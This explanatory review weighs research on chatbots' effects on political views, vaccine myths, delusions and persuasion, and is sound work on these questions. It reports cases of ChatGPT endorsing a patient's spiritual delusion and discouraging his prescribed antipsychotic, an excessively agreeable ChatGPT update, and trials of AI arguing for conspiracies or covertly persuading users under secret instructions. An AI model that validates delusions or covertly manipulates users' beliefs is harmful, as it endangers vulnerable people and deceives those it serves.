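There is little observational evidence on political views and trust. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says evidence is hard to come by on how people use chatbots for politics and how this affects their beliefs. Even the number of users is uncertain. According to CITP Blog, surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at 8% to 40%, depending on the question asked.

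The evidence on factual knowledge is better because researchers have run trials. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) combines randomised trials with a survey of 2,499 British adults. In the survey, 32% of chatbot users had sought information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In the trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web themselves. Researchers chose the questions, so this result may not hold for questions people choose themselves.

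The AI news service AInauten reports that, in a poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, people who often used AI for health information were more likely to believe myths about vaccines, even after adjustment for age, education, race and political party. These adjustments omit an obvious confounder, how much people doubted vaccines beforehand. Adjusting for party would remove only the part of that doubt associated with party. The poll supports an association, but not the claim that chatbots spread vaccine myths.

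### Delusions

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 with a questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality and may hold fixed false beliefs (delusions). People who had tried AI scored about the same as people who never had. But among those who used it several times a day, 47% had scores indicating elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users.

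Buck and Maheux did not adjust this comparison for anything. The risk ratio is 1.83, with an E-value of about 3.1, so few single traits would be strong enough to explain the whole gap, but loneliness, poor sleep and drug use could each explain part of it. Buck and Maheux accept that the symptoms may lead to AI use.

Their other main result partly follows from how they measured it. In the elevated-risk group, 25% agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% in the low-risk group. Someone who already believes that others control them is likely to agree with that statement whatever a chatbot has told them.

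Clinical records provide more serious cases but weaker comparisons. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. For 17 of them, this was their first psychotic episode, a higher proportion than among patients whose notes mentioned AI for other reasons. But the researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in only three patients and amplified existing symptoms in 18. Doctors may also ask more about recent habits when they first see a patient, which would raise the share of first episodes among the cases found.

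*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* reports potential harm from chatbot use in 38 Danish patients, most often worsened delusions. Researchers found these patients by screening the records of nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group about themselves or someone they knew. Descriptions consistent with delusions appeared in 55% of them. The group's form asked for reports of harm, so someone a chatbot had talked out of a delusion would have had no reason to fill it in. Most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The update could have caused this, but chatbot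 use was also growing, and the form opened in August 2025, when people with recent troubles were probably the most likely to write in.

| | People with the belief or symptom | Comparison group | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF poll | Believers in vaccine myths | Other people in the poll | Age, education, race, party |
| Buck and Maheux | Young adults at elevated risk | Young adults at low risk | Nothing |
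| Bergson and colleagues | 28 patients | 45 patients with other mentions of AI | Nothing |
| Danish records | 38 patients | None | – |
| Morrin and colleagues | 185 reports | None | – |

Individual case reports can at least establish the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed him with psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on the transcript of another patient's conversations. After he had taken a large dose of psilocybin, along with ketamine and cocaine, ChatGPT endorsed his belief in a spiritual awakening and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin think the recreational drugs are more likely than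 the chatbot to have caused the episode. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can prolong an illness, because the patient cited its advice when he at first refused treatment.

Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. If 20 in every 100,000 of them had a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 180,000 people a year, and many of them would talk to a chatbot about their delusions. To show that chatbots contribute to psychosis, researchers would need to know whether the rate is higher than it would have been without them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. It is plausible that they reinforce delusions in some people who are already ill, but there is very little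 evidence that they cause psychosis in healthy people. The cases are still a good reason to monitor patients' chatbot use and to make assistants less agreeable.

### What a persuasive chatbot can do

Persuasion experiments avoid self-selection because the researchers choose the assistant, the topic and the side it argues for. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later. In a review cited by Velez and colleagues, the average reduction across nine trials of this kind was 0.45 standard deviations.

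Later studies have examined how these conversations work and how far the results extend. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI condenses each person's theory into one sentence, which the person rates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) includes an experiment on theories about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Half the participants discussed the theories with an AI, a quarter read fixed information, and a quarter talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. The reading group matters because many people would have read something if they hadn't used a chatbot.

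The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which an AI argued for a theory. Together these trials are strong evidence that AI can change conspiracy beliefs, but the direction of the change depends on the AI's instructions. Outside a trial, a believer would have to start the conversation and accept an assistant that disagreed.

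Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

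Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The trials show that AI is more persuasive than these experts in text conversations, but most of the change fades.

Most people are more likely to use an assistant that agrees with them than one that tries to change their minds. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for or against their stated views. The opposing arguments reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, while the supporting arguments had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots entrench political opinions, though people who are already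 confident have little room to become more so.

PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment closer to ordinary use. Some people read Wikipedia entries about obscure historical events and others read GPT-4o's summaries, including some written in response to a neutral request. The summaries were accurate but differed in framing and emphasis. The researchers still chose the events and made sure people read about them, and readers had few existing opinions that could make them resist persuasion.

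### Eight weeks of ordinary conversations

An experiment on persuasion measures the effect of a conversation that the researcher has arranged. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have such conversations and how long the effect lasts:

average shift = share of people who have the conversation × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll in which 15% of respondents were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. If each of them had one conversation that made them 21 percentage points more likely to support the side the chatbot argued for, the average shift across all voters would be about 3 points that day. If only 15% of that shift lasted, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about half a point would remain months later. Even these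 estimates assume that the chatbot argued for the same side with everyone.

The 21 points come from the trial by Velez and colleagues, which compared arranged persuasion with hidden persuasion in people's own conversations. They built a chatbot platform, paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

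| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The chatbot argued against the policy with people who supported it and for the policy with people who opposed it. The 1 and 21 points are therefore shifts towards the side it argued for, not changes in overall support.

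Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's platform, but 40% still never encountered it. The effect was also small on people who met an argument only because of the instructions. The instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on this group was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

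Some people still noticed, as the group whose chatbot had secret instructions rated it as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. The trial is strong evidence that hidden instructions of this kind change opinions only slightly. The effect might be larger if a company trained a model to persuade or to argue more often. Participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week and knew they were in a study.

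Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it provides no estimate of how an ordinary, unmodified chatbot affects beliefs. A field study would have to randomly vary ordinary use to estimate this, for example by switching the assistant's memory on or off for several months, or by paying some users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did in their study of loneliness. It would need to measure people's views before the change and months afterwards. Conversation records would show who raised each subject, how they worded the question and what the assistant replied. Researchers would also need to know where people without the chatbot went for information, since a biased website could mislead them more than the chatbot would have.

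Such a study would have to be large. The trial by Velez and colleagues ended with 2,566 people and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 standard deviations or more. Reliably detecting the 0.034 effect they estimated would take more than twice as many people. The influence of an assistant that is not trying to persuade anyone may be smaller still.
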